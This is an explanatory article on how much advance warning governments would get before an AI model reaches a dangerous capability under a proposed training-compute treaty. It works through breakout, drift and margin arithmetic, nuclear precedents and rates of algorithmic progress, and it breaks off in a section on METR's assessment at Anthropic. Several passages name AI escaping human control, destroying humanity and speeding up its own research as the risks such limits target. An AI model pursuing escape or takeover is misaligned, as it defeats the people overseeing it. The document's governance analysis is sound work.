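# Warning time before an AI model becomes dangerous under a training-compute agreement

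## What warning time means and where the idea comes from

A training-compute agreement is a proposed international treaty under which governments would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. It would aim to keep every model below a danger level, a capability that the parties agree nobody should build, such as the ability to do AI research without people. No such agreement exists. If one did, much of its value would depend on whether governments had enough advance notice of a dangerous model to stop it. Arms-control specialists have asked the same question about nuclear weapons for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

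### What a compute limit counts

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model does well on a body of data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic operations, and training compute is the total number of these operations, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Using more chips multiplies that figure. Because newer chips are faster, a common unit is useful. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, roughly 10^15 operations a second at peak. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40 percent of peak would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

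A developer knows the inputs to that sum before the run begins, because it has to book the chips and plan the schedule, so a government can forbid a run before it starts. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. But they recommend using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and some models trained with little of it could still be dangerous. A treaty that uses compute as a hard ceiling relies on it more than they recommend.

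Capability cannot be measured in advance this way. To find out whether a model can design a virus or run a research program, somebody has to train it first, and by then a thief can copy it. Forecasting does not solve this problem. OpenAI tracks its models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, which has improved with each generation. But OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. The company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once it moved to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The essay predicts further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.7, but its author does not know what they will be.

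### Drift, breakout and the margin

A dangerous model can still be developed under a compute limit even if every party complies. Researchers keep finding better methods and data, so the compute needed for a given capability falls, which is called algorithmic progress. Suppose reaching the danger level takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and the treaty allows 10^26. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it reaches the permitted amount in a little over two years. The drift time is the time until algorithmic progress lets a model within the limit reach the danger level.

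The other route is breakout, in which a government or company breaks the agreement, perhaps by training above the limit in a hidden data center, and tries to reach the danger level. Breakout time runs from the start of the violation until the violator reaches that level. It does not end when the violator matches the best permitted model, because the agreement is designed to keep permitted models below the danger level. Drift and breakout are linked because new methods that reduce the compute needed to reach the danger level also help violators.

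Governments never have the whole of either period to work with. They spend part of it in ignorance. The detection delay lasts from the start of the violation, or of the unnoticed drift, until there is a finding that others can rely on, which may come well after the first suspicion. After that, governments need time to judge the finding, settle on a response and make it take effect, and this is the response delay. The accounting is a pair of subtractions:

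Warning time = drift time or breakout time − detection delay

Margin = warning time − response delay

Suppose a violator has a breakout time of 12 months, meaning it needs that long to reach the danger level. Inspectors establish the violation after 5 months, which leaves 7 months of warning. Governments need 4 months to stop the project, so the margin is 3 months. If better methods cut the breakout time to 8 months and nothing else changes, warning time falls to 3 months and the margin to minus 1. Governments would then stop the project a month too late, even though the inspectors worked as well as before.

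Shortening detection by a month adds as much to the margin as lengthening breakout by a month, so a treaty can focus on whichever term is easiest to change. The margin is also uncertain, because each term is an estimate and the errors can add up. If breakout could take 8 to 16 months, detection 3 to 7 and response 2 to 6, the middle values give a margin of 3 months, but the worst combination gives minus 5. A government that plans on the middle values is assuming that the errors will not all reduce the margin.

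Drift fits the same formula, but detection and response are different. Detection means noticing, from tests of permitted models and from research results, that the danger level is about to come within the limit. The response is to tighten the limit, which means asking parties who have broken no rules to accept stricter terms.

### The one-year target in the Iran deal

The best-known attempt to write such a calculation into an agreement is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. US officials defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, they estimated it at two to three months. The negotiators aimed for at least a year, which they thought was long enough to detect a rush to build a bomb and respond.

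They worked backward from that target to the limits. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, a bomb typically uses uranium at around 90 percent, and centrifuges raise the share. Breakout time therefore depends on how much enrichment remains and how fast the available centrifuges can do it. The deal slowed enrichment by cutting Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which 5,060 could go on enriching uranium for the next ten years. It also kept Iran further from bomb-grade uranium by limiting enrichment to 3.67 percent and the stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, for 15 years. A redesign of the reactor at Arak addressed the plutonium route. Inspectors would monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and the output of uranium mills for 25, to make a secret program harder.

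The stockpile limits mattered more than the enrichment percentages suggest, because a country with a large stock of low-enriched uranium has already done most of the work of reaching 90 percent. Enriching uranium from 0.7 to about 4 percent takes roughly two-thirds of that work, and reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, installed faster centrifuges, and from April 2021 enriched some of its uranium to 60 percent. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, told a congressional committee that Iran would have needed about 12 months to produce one bomb's worth of material in 2018 and now needed about 12 days. Detection also became harder because Iran ended some of the extra inspections in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022. Breakout time estimates what a party could do if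 it tried, and is only weak evidence of whether it will. Iran stayed days or weeks from a bomb's worth of uranium for more than two years, until Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, and no one has shown that it built a bomb in that time.

### How fast nuclear inspectors aim to be

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, was estimating times of this kind long before the Iran deal. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) sets the amount that matters, a "significant quantity", at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. It then estimates the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built all the necessary plants,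 tested the processes and prepared the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It excludes the time needed for transport and final assembly.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary says that detection time should roughly match conversion time in states where the agency has not ruled out hidden nuclear activity. In practice, the agency rounded this into a few standard timeliness goals.

| Diverted material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal for detection |
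|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

With conversion time in place of breakout time, the formula gives no warning time even at best, because the detection delay is at least as long as the conversion time. For bomb-ready metal, a state that diverted material just after an inspection could have finished its components weeks before the detection goal fell due. Transport and assembly add a little time. The system relies mostly on deterrence, which the 2001 glossary attributes to the risk of early detection. The Iran deal was also meant to give other governments time to act after discovery. The designers of an AI agreement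 have to choose between deterrence and time to act, and the formula above assumes the second, more demanding aim.

### Enriched uranium and AI chips

Scientific American reported that when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, it cited the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The Iran deal's limits on uranium enrichment are a closer match, because a compute agreement would also control an input to keep the finished product some time away, whereas missile treaties cover finished weapons.

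Advanced chips compare well with uranium as inputs. Large training runs need many of them, along with buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. The supply chain is in one respect narrower than the one for centrifuges, whose parts come from several countries. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on the German firm Zeiss for the optics. Each machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inspectors who wanted to count new chips from the factory onward would have few factories to watch.

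An AI agreement would start with millions of chips already sold and spread across many countries, with no complete register of who holds them. Some parties would already own models close to whatever danger level they agreed on. Iran, by contrast, had no bomb in 2015, and its declared centrifuges were in two plants that inspectors knew well.

Training methods and trained models also spread more easily than enriched uranium. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 must be physically transported, but a trained model is a file that can be downloaded, and once its developer has released it to the public, no treaty can undo the release. A better training method can leave a laboratory in a published paper or with an employee who changes jobs. Centrifuge designs have leaked too, and Iran's first centrifuges were based on stolen European designs. But whoever steals a centrifuge design still has to build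 thousands of centrifuges, while someone who learns a better training method can use it on chips already in place.

The most serious difference is that AI speeds up its own development. A stock of enriched uranium shortens the path to a bomb but doesn't make the centrifuges spin faster, whereas a permitted AI model can write code and run experiments for the project that is trying to build a forbidden one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated this inside Anthropic. According to its estimate, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the difference. OpenAI also reports a steep acceleration in 2026, but attributes it mainly to long-term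 research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The two are measuring different things at different companies, so they may both be right. Even the smaller role for automation that OpenAI describes matters for a treaty. If permitted models doubled a violator's speed and nothing else held the project back, the 12-month breakout in the example above would shrink to 6 months and the margin would fall from plus 3 months to minus 3. A higher limit therefore reduces warning time in two ways, because the violator starts nearer the danger level and has better AI help getting there.

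### Where policy stands in December 2026

AI companies have begun asking for limits, but governments have agreed to very little. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), including coordination with China as far as governments can verify it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei does not want a complete halt, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, went further in July and urged the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look*. The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, and on November 30 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind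 all spoke in favor of limits or human control within hours of each other. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes these events and finds that no new laws have followed. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November, but President Trump also told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how even that would work. There is still no treaty on training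 compute.

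## Choosing the danger level and the form of the limit

Nobody can calculate a margin until the parties decide which capability they want to prevent and what rule will keep developers from reaching it. Published proposals set the limit on training compute anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. They differ partly because of guesswork and partly because they disagree about what the limit is meant to prevent.

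### What counts as dangerous

The usual candidates for the danger level are AI that can do AI research without people, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and AI that escapes human control. The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with today's techniques. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Testing for that capability directly would be unsafe, because an AI that passed the test could kill everyone. The draft is therefore meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, which might lead to vastly superhuman AI within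 months or a few years.

Setting the danger level at a more advanced capability makes the warning time look longer. Suppose superintelligence takes ten times as much compute as automated research, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Choosing superintelligence as the danger level then adds about two years to the calculated warning time. But AI would be doing the research during those two years, which could shorten them to a few months. Setting the danger level at automated research gives a shorter warning time, but governments have more reason to trust it.

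The danger level can also be set too early to be useful. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. If the danger level is set at that kind of help, some permitted models may have reached it already, in which case the warning time ran out before the treaty began. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models as well as limit new training. A specialist model might also reach the danger level with less compute. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, suggests in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that an expert virology system deserves stricter treatment even if it can do little else.

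Escape from human control is the hardest of the three to test for, because it depends on what a model would do as well as what it can do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of. They therefore prefer compute as the trigger and would use capability tests to adjust that trigger.

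### The limits proposed so far

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an early draft treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate them from 10^21. Miotti calls the lower figure the "Danger Threshold", although it only marks where regulation starts. MIRI also chose 10^24 for its ban. It set a separate ceiling of 10^23 on post-training and would start monitoring at 10^22.

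*A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues (2025), aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and sets a ceiling a thousand times higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals and lists this ceiling as 10^27 FLOP, along with a limit of 10^19 operations a second. It also lists a ban at 10^25 FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues. Their original text is looser, and mentions 10^25 as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, with closer scrutiny for anything above it.

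| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Oversight from (FLOP) | Limits on operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 | None |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | No ceiling; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 in Koopmanschap and Barten's list; a trigger for scrutiny in the original | Not specified | None of their own |
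| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ceiling of 10^19; licences from 10^17 |
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ceiling of 10^20 for running models; reports from 10^18 |

Aguirre picked 10^27 because it was more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. He intends the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence and concedes that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't stop human-level AI that is powerful enough to do serious harm. For that he relies on licensing and on making developers legally liable for damage. MIRI wants to stop AI from advancing at all, so it sets its cap below the compute used to train the strongest existing models and also bans research into better training methods. A company could comply with Aguirre's cap for a while without changing its plans, but MIRI's would end large-scale training at once.

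The same number can also mean different things, depending on which compute the parties count. Suppose a developer spends 10^23 FLOP training a small model on text written by a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would add the larger model's compute to the small model's, for a total just over 10^26. MIRI's draft defines a training run as the process that adjusts a model's own parameters, so this run would count as 10^23. Inspectors would still have to approve it, but it would be well under the ceiling.

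### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. Companies use formulas called scaling laws to forecast the results of large training runs from small ones, but these formulas predict perplexity rather than practical abilities. They also assume that methods and data stay the same, when both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore describes its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this much compute will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts.

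MIRI based its ceiling on models that already existed and seemed safe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 is a little below both, and a run of that size cost around a million dollars in 2025. MIRI set the ceiling lower partly because it expected methods to improve during the one or two years before any agreement took effect. About a year of that time has now passed.

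The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. To prevent large modifications to existing models, the draft treats all further training of them as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP.

The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 7.3 days to reach it, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24. MIRI acknowledges that higher limits would be easier to police, since a run on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than one on 1,000, but gave this little weight.

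Some critics think the ceiling is far too low. The largest training runs by 2025 had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the ceiling, without causing a catastrophe. That is decent evidence about those models and the methods behind them, but much weaker evidence about what the same compute could produce with the methods of 2027, and a treaty has to last beyond 2027. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would lose a great deal of value.

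The uncertainty also affects MIRI's own ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Nobody can calculate how much warning time it leaves without knowing how much training compute makes a model dangerous. A lower ceiling is more likely to leave some warning time, but it would also prevent some useful models from being built.

### How a speed limit buys time

A ceiling on total compute makes a run illegal but does nothing to slow it down. A ceiling on operations per second does slow it down, by an amount that anyone can work out:

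Time for a training run = total operations ÷ operations per second

At 10^19 operations a second, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. At 10^20, it takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. These speeds are the peak output of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chips rarely run at their peak. If the limit applies to peak capacity and the developer gets 40 percent of it, the same runs take about 7.9 years and 289 days.

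Aguirre proposes his ceiling of 10^20 for the speed at which a finished model runs, not for training, so it would provide the 116 days only if the parties extended it to training. His plan would also require any cluster capable of 10^18 operations a second, about 1,000 H100-equivalents, to get regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing, and the authority could stop a training run by refusing to renew that permission.

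The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would probably restrict developers more than the 10^27 FLOP limit beside it. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* judges runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. A year at 10^19 operations a second comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer who obeyed that speed limit would not reach 10^27 FLOP within a year. With a speed limit of 10^20, a year would allow about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the limit on the total would be the tighter one.

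A speed limit also has to cover groups of data centers working together. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which training across separate sites needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them. If the limit applied to each site separately, ten sites at 10^19 could share a run and cut the time from 3.2 years to 116 days. A violator with hidden chips will ignore the limit, so the time then depends on how many chips it can hide.

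### Starting from a target breakout time

Negotiators could also choose the time first and derive the limits from it, as the designers of the Iran deal did with their one-year target. A proposal written shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 applies this idea to AI. Under its target, a skilled, well-funded team starting from permitted models would need at least two to three years to reach the danger level. The proposal defines that level as AI that can improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack.

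The case for a long target depends on AI speeding up its own development. Suppose the climb from 60 to 80 percent of the way to danger takes a year, and the climb from 80 to 100 percent takes six months. A violator that starts at 60 percent needs 18 months, while one that starts at 80 percent needs 6. Raising the permitted level by 20 points therefore cuts the breakout time by two-thirds, even though a model at 80 percent may be harmless in itself.

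The extra years protect against a bad estimate. The author wants to be confident of at least one actual year of warning, because many institutions hold their top-level meetings roughly once a year, but admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the estimate is three times too long, a three-year target still leaves one year, while a one-year target leaves four months.

The author thinks fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, so holding models at today's level would not meet the target. The proposal suggests deleting the strongest ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. It adds that a stricter limit on chips could make up for permitting a more capable model. Deletion can't set anyone back further than the best model already available for download, and the author estimates that such models are only six to eight months behind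 the leading closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of a two-to-three-year breakout time would therefore have to come from restrictions on chips and research.

Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided instead to keep the chips in use under monitoring, partly to make the agreement politically possible, and are optimistic that verification and enforcement would stop a violator in time. But their draft lets its governing council cap yearly chip production, so that no country can stockpile chips, leave the agreement and quickly train a dangerous model.

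A target breakout time states the agreement's purpose better than a number of operations does, and it gives the parties a reason to revise the limits when something changes. The parties would still have to estimate which limits meet the target. The Iran negotiators could calculate how many centrifuges would keep the breakout time at one year because the physics of enrichment is well understood, but nobody has a comparable formula for converting a two-year breakout time into a number of chips or FLOP.

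### The notice that current laws give

The European Union and California already use compute thresholds, but neither bans training above them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends, but they do not have to wait for permission.

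California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. The largest companies must also send, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state's emergency office. A company could therefore run a dangerous model internally for months before the state learned of it.

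MIRI's draft would give much earlier notice. The developer would have to hand over its code, its data and a compute estimate before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and could not start the run until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing.

### A worked example with a gap of 100 times

Suppose an agreement limits training to 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI proposes, and the danger level is fully automated AI research. Suppose also that reaching that level would take 10^26 FLOP with the methods of December 2026. Reaching it would then take 100 times as much compute as the agreement allows.

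The 10^26 figure is an assumption for the arithmetic, not an estimate. The gap would be a factor of 10 if the true figure were 10^25, and a factor of 10,000 if it were 10^28. The example also starts from models trained from scratch under the limit, so it leaves out the head start a violator could get from the larger models that already exist.

On these assumptions, the two proposals with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would permit a dangerous model from the first day, because that is ten times the danger level. Only a speed limit would delay it, and only briefly, since a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 116 days at 10^19 operations a second and less than 12 days at 10^20. At the faster speed, if a European developer learned only at the start of training that its model would cross 10^25 FLOP, it could finish before its two-week deadline to notify the Commission. California's law would first apply to a model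 that had already reached the danger level.

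## Estimating the time to danger when everyone complies

In the worked example, the limit is 10^24 FLOP, and reaching the danger level takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If every party complies, the drift time ends when algorithmic progress has reduced the compute needed to reach the danger level to the limit. To estimate the drift time, governments need to know the gap between the two figures and how fast compute requirements shrink each year. The size of the gap is a guess. Researchers have tried to measure the rate, and their estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of about 60.

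### From a gap to a number of years

Call the gap G, which is 100 here, and the yearly improvement g. At g = 3, a capability takes a third as much training compute as it did a year earlier. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of g^t, and it meets the limit when g^t equals G. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives:

Drift time in years = ln(G) ÷ ln(g)

With G = 100 and g = 6, that is 4.61 ÷ 1.79, or about 2.6 years.

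| Yearly improvement (g) | Drift time if G = 10 | Drift time if G = 100 | Drift time if G = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Each further factor of ten in the gap adds 2.1 years at g = 3 but less than seven months at g = 60. A government that lowers its limit tenfold gives up a lot of useful AI in either case, but gains much less time if progress is fast.

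Uncertainty about either g or the gap can change the estimated drift time by years. If g is 6 and the gap is between 10 and 1,000, the drift time is between 1.3 and 3.9 years. If the gap is 100 and g is between 3 and 60, the drift time is between 1.1 and 4.2 years. The formula also assumes that g stays constant and that abilities develop without sudden jumps.

### How researchers measure the rate

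New models outperform old ones because developers use more compute and better methods. Compute has grown and methods have improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The threefold figure comes from earlier work at Epoch AI on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first large training run, in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, write code or reason through a problem.

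Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting models on a common scale. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests, and estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 percent. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then related capability (C) to training compute (F):

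C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family, since those share the same methods and data. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for this, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of that gain through compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, hence the sixfold estimate.

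The estimate depends heavily on k, which was estimated from just twelve models. The first Llama family implies a g of 5, Llama 2 implies 4 and Llama 3.1 implies 20. Allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. In the running example, the drift time is 14 months if g is 50, but if g is 1 the danger level never comes within the limit. They also tracked the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not those were the most capable, and got a central estimate of 9 with a range of 3 to 40.

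The estimate of 60 comes from a quick analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025, which did not use the equation. For each score level on an index of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it identified the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The fall in compute from one of these models to the next gives a rate for each level. The weighted average of these rates was about 60 times a year, and the median was 16. In one case, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

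A critic objected that the result depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that used far more compute than they needed. If the first model to reach a score is this wasteful, the next one looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. The author recalculated without the two models. The average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic conceded the point.

Rates for individual score levels ran from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, which suggests the method is fragile. Many closed models are missing from the sample because there are no good estimates of their compute. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for similar tests, or because the models compute for longer before answering. Ho and colleagues tried much the same approach in an appendix, got estimates from 2 to 400 with a median of about 10, and judged it unreliable. The median of 16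 deserves more weight than the headline figure of 60, since a few extreme score levels can't move it far. After considering other studies, the author's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

### Which rate applies under a limit

The 60-fold and 16-fold figures measure how quickly developers match a capability that an existing model already has. These developers know the capability is possible and may know roughly how the first team achieved it. They can also train their own models on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. If an agreement works, no model has reached the danger level, so there is none to copy. The sixfold estimate fits this situation better, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data.

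Catch-up does matter at first, because many existing models are already above a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the best of them have abilities that would take 10^25 FLOP to reproduce from scratch today. Permitted models could close that factor of ten at the catch-up rate, which takes about seven months at g = 60. They would then have no stronger model to learn from, so the second factor of ten would take about 15 months at g = 6. The total is about 22 months, against 31 months at the sixfold rate throughout. Aguirre's way of counting compute includes the teacher model's compute, which would mostly prevent this faster progress. MIRI's would still allow it for any developer whose run the inspectors approved.

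A limit might also slow progress by keeping models small. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* in November 2025 that some improvements are worth more in larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with two examples. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The other is a 2022 correction to how developers split compute between model size and data.

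Suppose the Transformer was 10 times as efficient as the LSTM at the training scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A developer who switched in 2018 and then only built bigger models would appear to have improved its methods another tenfold, although it had not changed them. A fixed limit on training compute stops that kind of gain. Ho and colleagues assume methods improve at the same rate at every scale, but lacked the data to test this.

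The same essay estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, together amount to less than a factor of ten, or about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a gap of 100 would take more than 17 years to close. The essay checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and seven years later training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of 100 to better algorithms, data and software. In this case, a gap of 100 took seven years to close, so g was about 1.9.

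These slower figures are weak support for a long drift time. The essay's author claims no expertise in training language models and presents the split as a guess. The 30 percent figure leaves out better data and reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on its results from practicing tasks. Developers under a limit would keep using both. GPT-2's abilities are also so basic that the compute now needed to match them is a poor guide to the compute needed to train a model to reason or do research.

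Six is a reasonable central value for g in the running example, but a government should plan for a higher one, because overestimating g means tightening the limit earlier than necessary, while underestimating it means a permitted model reaches the danger level before anyone expects it.

### Whether a limit slows the research itself

Researchers need compute for experiments, so a strict enough limit might also hold back the discovery of better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this using 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted how much hardware the researchers had. Barnett works at MIRI, which favors banning research into better methods.

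Many of these improvements took very little computation to develop. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. A single permitted run in the running example could use 25,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed no full training run to confirm. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

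Barnett then asked which improvements researchers could still have made under a cap. Limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, or limiting hardware to eight H100s, would each have ruled out only about half of them. Both caps are much stricter than a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on each run, which doesn't limit the number of small experiments, so a limit like MIRI's would do little by itself to slow the discovery of methods like these.

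The study may understate the compute needed, because published papers rarely report failed experiments and later teams often had to confirm a method at larger scale. It may also overstate the compute needed, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. They might also have looked for methods that suit small training runs, since those methods shorten the drift time most. The study covers only pretraining and only methods used in two open models, so it can't show what post-training research requires or what closed companies have found.

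The compute used per improvement also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding improvements that used almost none. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps near those levels might then begin to slow research. But researchers may be using more compute simply because they have more of it.

Counting improvements also doesn't measure their value. If all 36 mattered equally, losing half would halve the pace of progress. In the formula, halving ln(g) would lower g from 6 to about 2.4 and double the drift time to 5.1 years. The effect would be smaller if the surviving half included the most valuable improvements, as the Transformer's small compute requirement suggests it might.

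A direct restriction on research could achieve more. At g = 6, halving the pace of research adds as much time as lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, and developers could keep training models of the permitted size. Cutting the pace by three-quarters would extend the drift time to about ten years. MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to do this, and Barnett concludes that compute caps probably need legal restrictions alongside them. Nobody has tried such a ban, so nobody has measured how much it would slow progress, even if every party obeyed it. It also would not affect methods that companies have already found and kept secret. If those became known, g could stay high for a while after research stopped.

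### The acceleration inside Anthropic

All these estimates of g describe the past, and AI now does part of the research. The best evidence on how much difference this makes is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. METR studied the company from August 12 to October 29 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff conducted about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and counts of code written.

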